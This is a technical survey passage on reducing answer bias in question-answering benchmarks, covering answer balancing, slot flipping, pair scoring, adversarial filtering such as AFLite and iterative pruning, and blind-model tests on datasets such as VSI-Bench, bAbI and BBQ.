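Two later benchmarks start from the original MUSIC-AVQA test, so they don't measure the bias that remained after Liu and colleagues' additions. In *Look, Listen, and Answer*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that the STG model scores 54.09% on the original test when it gets only the questions. They kept the biased training data because they doubted that anyone could collect completely unbiased data, and changed the test instead. They used a paraphrasing tool to reword every question 25 times and kept the rewordings that at least two of three annotators approved. MUSIC-AVQA-R, the resulting benchmark, has 211,572 test questions, up from 9,129, and a vocabulary of 465 words, up from 93.

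They also split the answers within each type of question into frequent and rare ones, and found that existing models did badly on the rare answers. STG, for instance, seemed to have learned that questions with "is" and "playing" usually have the answer "yes". Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FortisAVQA and MAVEN*, reached the same conclusion with 12 models and an improved way of splitting the answers. Under the old rule, an answer was rare if it had at most 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer. With two possible answers, both could therefore count as rare if neither had more than 60% of the questions.

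The paraphrases help test whether a model depends on exact wording, but they don't change the answer prior. Each question has about 23 versions, all with the same answer, so always guessing the most common answer scores about the same as before. Despite its size, the test also provides no more independent evidence than the 9,129 original questions.

### Changing the slots until the answer flips

When a template has slots, a builder can often get the rarer answer by changing the slot values for an input already in the benchmark. DCQA (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) has 699,051 questions, made from 324 templates, about charts in computer-generated documents. At first, 35.16% of its yes/no questions had the answer "yes" and 64.84% had the answer "no". For each yes/no template with too many "no" answers, Wu and colleagues changed the slot values in some of those questions to make the answer "yes",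 until the two counts were equal or differed by one.

If a chart gives March sales as 40, changing the question "Were sales in March above 60?" to "Were sales in March above 30?" turns the answer from "no" to "yes". This keeps the number of questions the same and requires no new chart. Judging by the totals, DCQA needed this change for about 30,000 of its 217,000 yes/no questions.

Afterwards 49.26% of the answers were "yes" and 50.74% "no". Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't balance a few templates this way and left them alone, since their answers weren't badly skewed. These were most likely templates without a useful slot, such as one asking whether the bars in a chart are horizontal, where only a new chart can give the other answer. The templates they left alone probably account for almost all of the remaining skew. "No" still leads by about 3,200 questions, and a difference of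 one question in every balanced template would explain at most 324 of them.

Flipping answers this way can create a new cue. If a builder gets most of the "yes" answers by lowering the threshold in "Were sales in [month] above [number]?", low numbers will go with "yes" and high numbers with "no". The template is then exactly balanced, but a blind model can guess the answer from the number. To avoid this, the builder can draw several candidate values that give the wanted answer and choose among them so that each range of values has as many "yes" as "no" answers.

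DCQA doesn't seem to have a strong cue of this kind. Three of the models that Wu and colleagues trained on it scored between 49% and 51% on the yes/no questions, although they had both the questions and the charts. Always answering "no" would have scored about 65% on the unbalanced version, so balancing showed that these models had learned almost nothing about how to answer them. The paper's own model scored 77.5%.

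### Choosing the answer first

When a program draws the input, the builder can choose the answer first. Nuseir, Vannahme and Ebner do this for counting in *A balanced Counting Visual Question Answering dataset*. For each object and each count from 0 to 10, their generator puts that many copies of the object on random squares of a chessboard, fills the other squares with other objects, renders the picture, and writes "How many [objects] are in the image?" Each of the 11 answers is correct for 306 of the 3,366 counting questions, so always giving the same answer scores 9.1%.

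CLEVR's random scenes produce few large counts. Choosing the count first and then building a scene to match avoids this shortage, and it takes one rendering per picture, whatever the count.

The method also works for yes/no questions. For a picture with A copies of an object, the generator asks "Are there [A] [objects] in the image?", which has the answer "yes", and then repeats the question with a different number, which makes the answer "no". The second number is A + 6 if A is 4 or less, and A − 5 otherwise. So the answer to "Are there 3 dogs in the image?" is "yes" for pictures with three dogs and "no" for pictures with eight. Each number comes up equally often with each answer, so a blind model can't beat 50%.

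Equal counts don't make the questions good, though. The wrong number is always five or six away from the true one, so a model only has to tell a few dogs from many. Choosing the distance at random between 1 and 10 would keep the balance and make some of the questions harder. Usually only the counted object has many copies, so a model can also often be right by counting whatever is most repeated, without reading which object the question names.

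Nuseir and colleagues' questions about whether an object is present have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall, but not for each object. They pick the objects for "no" questions from a set that the generator keeps out of the background, so a blind model may learn that the answer for these objects is usually "no".

Two older models scored 45.09% and 25.76% on a version with one counting question for every two yes/no questions about number and two about presence. Choosing valid answers at random would score 0.2 × 9.1% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 42%, so the better model had learned very little, and the other did worse than always answering "yes".

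### Why pairs are harder to guess

Even when a template's answers are perfectly balanced, a blind model can guess from the slot values, as the loudness comparisons in DAQA suggest. Scoring in pairs prevents this. Each pair has one question and two inputs with different answers, and the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

A blind model receives the same text for both inputs in a pair. If it always gives the same answer to the same text, it gets at most one of the two right. It therefore scores at most 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs, however much it has learned about answer counts, slot values or the world.

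A blind model that answers at random does a little better on pairs. Suppose it answers "yes" with probability q. Its chance of getting both right is

q × (1 − q) ≤ 1/4

with the maximum at q = 1/2. The same limit holds for questions with more than two options, because the probabilities of the two correct answers can't add up to more than 1, and their product is then at most 1/4. Guessing evenly among four options gets a pair right only 1/16 of the time.

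The limit depends on the model answering the two questions separately. If both inputs appear in the same conversation, a model can infer that the answers must differ. Multiple-choice options also have to be in the same order for both inputs, or the order could reveal the answer.

Models can score much lower on pairs than on single questions. Goyal and colleagues found that HieCoAtt, a 2016 model, answered only 13.5% of VQA v2's pairs correctly after training on VQA v1, although it scored about 50% on single questions. It gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of the pairs. Training on the balanced data raised the share of correct pairs to 17.7% and reduced the share with identical answers to 49.4%.

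A balanced benchmark may already contain pairs of questions with the same wording and opposite answers. Liu and colleagues found 1,643 such pairs among the yes/no questions in their balanced test, without collecting new data. On these pairs, AVST got 52.4% right, LAVISH 54.47%, and Liu and colleagues' own model 58.86%. The pairs stop a model from guessing from the question alone, but the two videos may look nothing alike, so they don't test fine differences.

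#### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses groups of two photographs and two questions. Changing only the photograph or only the question changes the answer, so a model can't do well by ignoring either one. The benchmark has 7,600 English questions, three quarters of them yes/no and the rest multiple choice with two options. The table gives the percentage that each model got right, counted three ways.

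| | Single questions | Both photographs for a question | All four in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

The design stopped blind guessing from working. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, without the images, on half of each of several older benchmarks. It scored well above chance on the other half, sometimes as high as a model trained with the images. On NaturalBench, it scored at chance after the same training.

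The first two columns also show how often a model gave both photographs the same answer. With two possible answers, that happens when it gets exactly one of the two right, so

share of pairs with the same answer = 2 × (single score − pair score)

This is 84% for BLIP-2, 59% for LLaVA-1.5, 34% for GPT-4o and 25% for o3. BLIP-2 beats chance on single questions but falls well below it on pairs, because it mostly gives the same answer to both questions.

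A model with a low pair score may still be able to tell the two photographs apart. The researchers took the probability each model gave to each answer and moved the cut-off between the answers, separately for each question, until the model answered the two photographs differently. GPT-4o's pair score rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Guessing would score 50% under this rule, because there are only two ways to assign the answers. The models could usually tell which photograph fitted "yes" better, even when they had answered "yes" to both or "no" to both.

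#### Minimal video pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) applies pair scoring to 55,000 multiple-choice questions about physical events, with videos from nine sources. Each question has two videos that look nearly the same but have opposite answers. People scored 92.9%, the best open model 40.2% and random guessing 25%. If a model's errors on the two videos were independent, a pair score of 40.2% would correspond to about 63% on single questions.

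Closely matching the two videos also keeps a model from learning which answer goes with which room or objects. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, recommends such pairs for countering models' reliance on appearance, and lists other checks, such as giving the model a single frame or the frames in the wrong order. Pair scoring also works for models that can't read questions. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) turns the benchmark into a test of whether a video is physically plausible, and still counts a pair as correct only if both predictions are right.

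#### What pairing costs

Finding the second input takes the most work. For NaturalBench, the researchers looked for pairs of captioned photographs that two image-and-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched with the wrong captions. They took about 2,000 pairs from one photo collection, and people then discarded about 800 because one caption fitted both photographs. ChatGPT wrote questions for the remaining 1,200 pairs, two people answered each question, and a question stayed only if they agreed on the correct answer. This produced 3,600 questions. The researchers kept only about 1,000 of 3,300 pairs from the next collection. This method is still much less work than searching through 24 images for every question, but it makes the benchmark harder than ordinary photographs would, especially for the many models in the comparison that use CLIP to process images.

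Pairing can take little work if the builder has good annotations. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, a program paired the videos for the minimal pairs benchmark automatically from existing datasets. A template generator can do the same by grouping its questions by template and slot values and matching each "yes" with a "no". Questions that have only one answer in the whole collection have no match and drop out, as the questions about yellow bananas did in VQA v2.

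Scoring by pairs also makes each result less certain. A benchmark with 1,000 questions has 500 pairs, so a pair score of 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 points for a score of 63% on the single questions. Pair scoring also roughly doubles the effect of labelling errors. If 2% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect model loses 2% of the single questions but almost 4% of the pairs.

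## Removing the questions a blind model predicts

All the methods so far require the builder to choose question groups, and a cue that cuts across the groups can survive the balancing. In AGQA, the builders balanced the answers for "holding a dish", but the mention of a refrigerator still revealed the answer. Pruning needs no groups. A blind model tries to predict the answer to every question, and the builder removes the questions it predicts best, whatever makes them predictable.

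### Scoring, removing and scoring again

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train a blind model on some of the questions and score its predictions on the others. Repeat with different splits until every question has a score.
2. Remove a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
3. Train new models on the questions that remain, and score them again.
4. Stop after removing a fixed number of questions, or when too few score above a threshold.

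No question can get its score from a model that trained on it, because that model might simply remember the answer.

The rescoring matters because each removal changes which answers are common. Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions, of which 60 have the answer "2", 25 have "3" and 15 have "4". A blind model that has learned only these counts gives its highest scores to the questions with the answer "2". The table compares removing 60 questions at once with removing them ten at a time.

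| Stage | Twos | Threes | Fours | Score for always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Remove 60 at once | 0 | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| Remove 40 in batches of ten | 20 | 25 | 15 | 41.7% |
| Remove 60 in batches of ten | 10 | 15 | 15 | 37.5% |

Removing 60 questions at once makes the benchmark slightly easier to guess. When questions are removed in batches, 3 becomes the most common answer after four rounds, so the fifth round removes questions with the answer 3. Smaller batches need more training runs. The Test-set Stress-Test takes 36 minutes on VSI-Bench, so ten rounds would take up to six hours.

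### AFLite

The loop comes from AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"), which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues used to build *WinoGrande* (2019), a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one question, one man woke at nine and another at six, and the model has to work out which had less time to get ready. People wrote the questions in pairs, in which a small change of wording flips the answer.

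Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 6,000 questions and then discarded those questions. They used RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 or so into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers on these embeddings, each with a different random set of 10,000 questions. They scored each question by the share of classifiers not trained on it that predicted its answer correctly. Each round removed up to 500 questions with scores of at least 75%, and the process stopped when fewer than 500 qualified, leaving 12,282 questions.

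One pair of questions that AFLite removed was about a monkey that loved playing with balls and ignored some blocks. The toy he found "exciting" was the one he loved, so a model could answer by matching the positive words. Counting words doesn't easily find this kind of pattern. When Sakaguchi and colleagues tried removing questions whose individual words were associated with one answer, their measure of how far the embeddings separated the two answers fell only from 2.53 to 2.42. Removing questions at random lowered it to 2.51, and AFLite lowered it to 0.12, though AFLite had the advantage of working on the same embeddings that the measure used.

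AFLite often removed only one question of a pair, leaving about a third of the remaining questions without a partner. A builder who plans to score models on pairs should therefore add the two questions' predictability scores and keep or remove both together.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) set out the theory behind AFLite in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. Ideally, one would find the subset of a given size on which the best classifier scores lowest, but there are too many subsets to try, so AFLite repeatedly scores the questions and removes the most predictable ones in batches. They tested it on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Removing the most predictable examples in a single pass, with a single model, lowered it only to 72.1%.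 This comparison changes both the number of passes and the number of models, but it suggests that repeating the scoring helps.

Both applications of AFLite had a weakness that blind pruning mostly avoids. The classifiers saw the whole example, so AFLite couldn't distinguish examples with a giveaway from examples that were just easy. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may have removed easy cases that had no giveaway. When the blind model doesn't see the video, pruning can't remove a question just because the video makes the answer obvious.

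The drop in human accuracy may also come from bad labels. A question with the wrong stored answer is hard to predict, so it tends to stay in the benchmark. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers and the builder removes the 500 most predictable, the error rate can rise from 2% to 4%. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 models on test data and found that filtering with stronger models left examples on which the human annotators agreed less. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model, and nearly every model dropped several places on the set it had helped filter. A builder should therefore avoid filtering with a model that will later appear in the results.

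### Filters without training

A simpler approach is to ask existing language models the questions without the images and drop the ones they answer correctly. This takes one pass over the questions and no training.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes how the builders of MMStar removed questions that language models could answer without the images. They pooled 22,401 questions from six benchmarks, gave them to eight language models, and kept the 11,607 that at most two models got right. Three experts then picked 1,500 by hand. On the final benchmark, 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% without the images, compared with 24.6% for random choice. The lowest scores probably reflect refusals to answer, since the smallest model, which had the fewest safety restrictions, scored highest.

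This filter removes some good questions. Suppose a question has four options and nothing in the text points to the right one. If eight models guess independently, there is about a 32% chance that three or more will be right and the filter will remove the question. The models' guesses are probably not independent, so the actual share removed may differ.

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) filtered MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions, by giving each question to four language models ten times each. They dropped a question if at least three models were right more than five times. The repetition guarded against luck, since a model choosing at random each time has only a 2% chance of being right that often. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions. Experts dropped another 70 and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, because language models could still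 guess some answers from the options.

Both filters depend on models from 2024. In 2026, Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered 48%, 50% and 45% of MMMU-Pro's questions correctly without the images. Random guessing would score about 25% even if every question had only four options. The newer models know more, and some may have been trained on the published questions.

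Neither filter checks for patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark's own questions. The Test-set Stress-Test gained little on MMStar, whose questions come from many sources, but a template benchmark could have far stronger patterns that a language model would miss unless it was trained on the benchmark's questions.

#### Removing everything that any model gets right

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions and 240 of the 1,042 in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images.

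Lucky guesses could account for much of that loss. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of completely unguessable questions. The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. With the images, GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, which is below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so whenever it gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. Its blind score on these questions is therefore zero, and the gap between its scores with and without images is not evidence of whether the filter worked. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the filtering.

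### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues adapted the loop to benchmarks with an image or video and called it Iterative Bias Pruning. The bias scores come from the Test-set Stress-Test, so the scoring model never gets the image or video, whereas AFLite's classifiers use the whole input.

They tried pruning on VSI-Bench with a version of LLaVA-Video-7B that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 questions. These covered every question type in the benchmark except route planning, with at most 20 questions per type for each room.

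The fine-tuning had raised the score by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without, so about 92% of the gain was available blind.

Brown and colleagues then made VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. Their project page says they used Iterative Bias Pruning, but the revised paper says they wrote a separate filter for each type of question and chose by hand how many questions to remove.

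| Model and questions | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all questions | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, all questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Original model, debiased questions | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, debiased questions | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The filters lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 12.7 points without video and by 8.4 points with it. On the debiased questions, fine-tuning raised the score by 11.7 points without video and by 17.4 points with it. The gain without video was about two thirds of the gain with video, down from 92% before filtering, so fine-tuning still mostly taught the model to guess.

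The effect varied between models. For Cambrian-S, which had the highest blind score of the seven models tested, the gap grew from 19.2 points on all questions to 26.0 on the debiased ones. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had one of the lowest blind scores and so little guessing for the filters to remove, the gap shrank slightly, from 9.0 to 8.5.

#### Why the control is random removal

Removing a random half of a benchmark would also change the gap, so the right comparison is with many random removals of the same size. On average, these leave the gap where it was, and the spread among them measures how far it can move by chance.

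For the fine-tuned model, ten random removals of 54% of the questions gave an average gap of 12.4, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The filters gave a gap of 16.7, about seven standard deviations higher, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

Random removal can also match the number of questions the filters took from each type. The filters removed far more of some types than of others, and the gap is bigger for some types, so the change in the mix of questions could affect the overall gap by itself. When random removal matched these numbers, the gap was again 12.4, so the change in mix doesn't account for the improvement.

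The automated loop did less well than the hand-written filters.

| How Brown and colleagues chose the questions to remove | Removed | Gap | Gap after random removal at the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written filters for each type | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Loop, ranking multiple-choice and numerical questions separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Loop, same share of every type | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
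| Loop, same number from each type as the filters | 54.0% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) | 12.4 |

At its best, the loop widened the gap by about half as much as the filters did. Ranking questions only by answer format barely widened it, even though the average bias score fell with every batch. Removing the questions with the highest bias scores always lowers the average, so a falling average does not show that the benchmark has improved.

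Brown and colleagues applied the same control to MMMU and found that their pruning did not clearly beat random removal. They removed the 100 of its 900 questions on which training had raised the blind model's score most, and the gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5. Over 1,000 random removals of 100 questions, the gap averaged 6.69, with a standard deviation of 0.58 and a maximum of 8.75, so roughly one random removal in twelve would do as well as the pruning. This is the expected result for a benchmark with no learnable patterns, where the scores used to choose which questions to remove are mostly noise.

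### What pruning gets wrong

#### The mix of questions changes

VSI-Bench has questions about relative direction at three difficulty levels. The filters removed 324 of the 378 medium questions (85.7%) and 5 of the 217 easy ones (2.3%).

| Direction questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 217 | 212 |
| Medium | 378 | 54 |
| Hard | 373 | 116 |
| Share that are easy | 22% | 55% |

A score on direction questions now depends mostly on the easy ones. *ReTAC* (2026) weights the benchmark's eight tasks equally, so a heavily pruned task still counts as much as the others, but this doesn't correct for changes in the mix of difficulty levels within a task. *World As a Program* (2026) reports 84.8% for direction on the debiased questions, which isn't comparable with a score on the full set unless both scores are averages of separate results for the three levels. The 54 medium questions are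 also too few for a precise result, since a score of 50% on them has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points.

#### Different probes choose different questions

Brown and colleagues compared 200 questions that the fine-tuned language model chose for removal with 1,000 that the random forest chose. The lists shared 68 questions. Two random lists of those sizes would share about 39, so the agreement was not much better than chance. The forest removed 31.2% of the object-size questions, and the language model removed 0.4%. The two models used slightly different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

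Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B as the language model also changed the ranking. About 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. The questions that get pruned therefore depend on the probe, and a builder can't assume that questions one probe missed are safe. Removing every question that either probe flags would cover more cues but remove more questions.

#### Nobody has tested what remained

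Brown and colleagues didn't run the Test-set Stress-Test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, though they recommend running it before releasing any refined version. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) already treats the debiased set as clean. It reports that its two models each scored only 6.3 points lower on that set than on the full benchmark (56.4 versus 62.7, and 57.0 versus 63.3), and takes this as confirmation of robust spatial understanding.

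The size of a drop in score can't show whether a model has learned to use the video. LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points before fine-tuning and 8.4 after, although most of its gain from fine-tuning came from guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-7B also lost 6.3 points. The models in *Ouroboros-Spatial* may well have learned to use the video, but blind scores on both sets would be better evidence.

The fine-tuned model's blind score of 32.0 may be too low, because that model learned its answer counts from unpruned questions. A blind model trained on questions like those that remain might find new patterns and score higher, which would narrow the gap of 16.7.

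#### Removing typical cases makes unusual ones predictable

Such a pattern can arise with object sizes. VSI-Bench asks for the length of an object's longest side, and its beds average 216 cm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 100 questions about beds, 80 about beds 215 cm long and 20 about children's beds 150 cm long. Under the benchmark's partial credit, a guess of 215 gets full marks for an ordinary bed and 0.2 for a child's bed, because it is 43% too long and passes only the two loosest of the ten tolerances. A guess of 150 gets full marks for a child's bed and 0.4 for an ordinary one.

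A builder now uses a language model's general knowledge to find guessable questions. The model predicts ordinary beds well, so the builder removes 70 of them.

| Questions | Ordinary beds | Children's beds | Always guess 215 | Always guess 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 80 | 20 | 84% | 52% |
| After pruning | 10 | 20 | 47% | 80% |

After pruning, the score of a blind model with ordinary knowledge of furniture falls from 84% to 47%. But a blind model trained on similar pruned questions can learn that beds in this benchmark are short, and it scores 80%. Pruning also lowers the score of a model that guesses the usual length when it can't see the bed clearly, though that guess would be sensible in a real room. Phang and colleagues suspect something similar in AFLite's results, where filtering with a weak model may keep examples that contradict common rules of thumb.

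Retraining the scoring model after each batch would catch the problem. Once 20 beds of each kind were left, a guess of 150 would score 70% and a guess of 215 only 60%, so the next round would start to remove children's beds. But a guesser would still score 70% on an even split, because partial credit rewards guesses that are roughly right. Pruning can't fix this unless it removes all the beds.

To make object sizes harder to guess, Brown and colleagues suggest removing categories whose sizes hardly vary, such as dishwashers, or choosing objects so that sizes vary more within each category. The builder has to choose the objects before generating the questions, while there are still scans to draw from.

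## Checking text benchmarks, where the input is also text

When the input is a passage, a builder can run the same language model on the passage and question together, on the question alone, or on the passage alone. This is simpler than testing an image model, which may need a blank picture in place of the real one. But a short story may allow so few sensible questions that a model can guess the answer without the question. And if the passage is about real people or events, the model may have learned the answer in training.

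### Stories from a simulated world

In bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, a program writes both the story and the question. Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced it in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). The program simulates a small world, typically with four people, six places and three objects, where the people walk around, pick things up and put them down. It turns each event into a sentence, such as "Mary got the football there", fills in a question template, such as "Where is the [object]?", and takes the answer from the state of the world. Each task tests one skill, such as counting or working out where an object has gone. Researchers still use the tasks, for example in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025).

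Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how well a model does on these tasks when it can use only the question or only the passage. They kept the model the same, a small neural network that looks up stored sentences, and changed the data. For the question-only test, they randomised the passages. For the passage-only test, they kept each passage with its answer but gave it a random question. They trained the model on the altered data, so it could learn how often each answer occurs.

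The table gives the accuracy on eight of the tasks, in percent.

| Task | Example question | Question only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one supporting fact | Where is Mary? | 18 | 53 | 100 |
| 2, two supporting facts | Where is the football? | 17 | 86 | 100 |
| 6, yes/no | Is John in the playground? | 50 | 48 | 100 |
| 7, counting | How many objects is Daniel holding? | 48 | 85 | 94 |
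| 13, pronouns for two people | Where is Daniel? | 18 | 94 | 94 |
| 16, induction | What color is Greg? | 26 | 47 | 48 |
| 18, size | Will the box fit in the suitcase? | 91 | 53 | 93 |
| 20, motives | Why did John go to the kitchen? | 70 | 100 | 100 |

Most of these tasks would have passed an ordinary blind test, which hides the passage. Question-only scores on tasks 1, 2 and 13 are almost exactly the one in six expected from guessing among six places. But passage-only scores were 86% on task 2, 94% on task 13, and at least 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. Task 6 is an example of a sound yes/no task, since its question-only and passage-only scores are both at chance.

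Kaushik and Lipton also list tasks 3 and 16 among those where their model scored as well with the passage alone as with the full text. This is weaker evidence, because the model scored only 39% and 48% on these tasks with the full text, while Weston and colleagues had already reached 100% on both with a model that learned from marked supporting sentences. The match may only show that Kaushik and Lipton's model was poor at these tasks.

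#### Why the story gives the answer away

According to *Dyna-bAbI* (2021), a later benchmark built on the same design, the generator first samples a sequence of events and then a question that is valid for the resulting story. A question is valid only if the story determines its answer, and the early part of a story determines very little.

*Reasoning in Vector Space* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2015) prints some of the real stories. In one from task 2, Mary goes to the kitchen, gets the football and travels to the garden, while Sandra goes to the office. The question is "Where is the football?" The football is the only object in the story, so a model that knows the task can infer the question. The same question comes up twice more as the story continues, and the answer is "garden" each time. In a counting story, Mary takes an apple and John walks to the office. The question is how many objects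 Mary is carrying, and she is the only person who has picked anything up.

Task 20 is guessable for a related reason. The simulated people follow rules, such as that a hungry person goes to the kitchen. If a story stops at "Daniel is hungry", the only question to ask is where Daniel will go. The rules also let a model guess answers without the story, since few motives could explain a trip to the kitchen. In *why id-3 is true?*, noneUsername (2023), a user of a dataset-sharing site, was puzzled by an item in which a bored character will go to the garden, though the story never mentions one. A model can get such items right only by learning the rules from other questions. Weston and colleagues intended models to do this, but it means the task measures whether a model has memorised a short list of rules.

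A builder can check for this without training a model, because the generator can list every valid question for a story. If the generator picks among those questions evenly, a guesser who sees the story but not the question can expect to score the share of them that have the most common answer. That share is 100% in the football story. It is 50% in a story where Mary has gone to the bathroom and John to the hallway, which is three times the one in six for guessing without the story. A builder can average this share over all stories and reject any story where it is too high, continuing the simulation until a second object or a third person is somewhere else.

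#### Why the size questions give themselves away

In task 18 the leak is in the question. A blind model scores 91%, compared with 93% for a model that also gets the story. With chance at 50%, the chance-corrected retention is (91 − 50) / (93 − 50), or 0.95, so the story adds almost nothing to the score. If the blind model always answers some questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 91% means that it guesses on only 18% of them.

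The generator's files suggest the cause. *world sizes*, the list of things that this task can mention, contains a suitcase, a container, a box, a treasure chest, a box of chocolates and a chocolate. It fixes the size of the chocolate at 0.5 and the box of chocolates at 1, so the answer for that pair never changes. It sets no size for the other four. If those are always larger, and the program draws their sizes afresh for each story, then 18 of the 30 ordered pairs have a fixed answer. A blind model that has learned those answers and guesses on the other pairs would score about 80%, which is still short of 91%. *bAbI tasks*, the documentation for the published generator, describes the code as a rewrite that can't reproduce the released data exactly, so the original may have fixed more sizes. Drawing every size at random, as CLEVR did with the attributes of its objects, would remove the pattern.

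### Answers that a model already knows

Weston and colleagues also released bAbI in Hindi and in a shuffled English version that people can't read. A model that relies on outside knowledge of English should do worse on the shuffled version. But shuffling doesn't change how often each answer occurs, so a model that has learned those frequencies would score about the same on the original and shuffled versions, and comparing them can't detect this kind of guessing.

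Kaushik and Lipton's results on two news benchmarks suggest another defence, which is to replace names with neutral labels. In both benchmarks, the model fills in a name missing from a sentence about the news. The CNN benchmark replaces all names with neutral labels, while Who-did-What keeps them. Without the article, the same type of model scored 25.6% on CNN and 41.8% on Who-did-What, against 77.8% and 67.0% with the full input. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorise facts about particular people. But chance is also much higher on Who-did-What, where a question has only 3.5 candidates on average, while a CNN article mentions an average of 26 people, places or organisations. Still, neutral labels are easy to add when a program writes the passages.

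They found the smallest leak in SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text from an encyclopedia-style passage. The model's word-overlap score was 4.0 without the real passage and 79.1 with it. A 2026 language model would probably score much higher without the passage, because it has general knowledge that the 2018 model lacked. Low blind scores from that period need to be measured again.

### Balanced on the wrong variable

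The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a language model relies on stereotypes when it lacks evidence. It is exactly balanced in several respects, but one answer is still right half the time. Many later benchmarks copy this design.

Each template introduces two people. In an invented example, a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old both start a computing course. The negative question is "Who struggled?" and the non-negative one is "Who learned quickly?" The options are the two people and "unknown". The ambiguous context gives no other information, so "unknown" is the right answer to both questions. The disambiguated context adds a sentence that answers them, such as "The 60-year-old had to repeat the first week, while the 25-year-old finished early."

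*BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to stereotypes in Bangladesh, in Bangla and English. Its program turns each new template into eight items by combining two contexts, two questions and two orders of the options.

| Context | Question | Correct answer | Position in the first order | Position in the second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Negative | Unknown | B | C |
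| Ambiguous | Non-negative | Unknown | B | C |
| Disambiguated | Negative | Stereotyped person | A | B |
| Disambiguated | Non-negative | Other person | C | A |

Their program enforces an even split of contexts, an even split of questions, and a ratio of 2:3:3 for correct answers in positions A, B and C. The table has that ratio, so always picking the same position scores at most 37.5%. But "unknown" is right for four of the eight items, because half the contexts are ambiguous. Always answering "unknown" therefore scores 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing. To make all three answers equally common, the builder needs two disambiguated items for every ambiguous one.

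Gomes and colleagues reached this ratio differently. For each new template, they also wrote a version in which the evidence contradicts the stereotype, so that the 25-year-old repeats the week. Their main test uses the 360 templates that Bangladeshi annotators approved and for which this version was usable. The second version adds four disambiguated items per template and no ambiguous ones, so "unknown" is the right answer for 4 of 12 items and each person is the right answer for four. They added it to test whether a model still prefers the stereotyped person when the evidence points to the other one, and the even split of answers was a side effect.

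The templates adapted from the original benchmark keep its blocks of four items, two ambiguous and two disambiguated, so "unknown" is still the correct answer to half of their items.

Scoring the two contexts separately works in either case, because a constant answer then can't score well on both. The table gives their English results on the new templates, in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, for benchmarks with eight and twelve items per template.

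| | Ambiguous | Disambiguated | Eight items pooled | Twelve items pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.9 | 99.2 | 58 | 72 |
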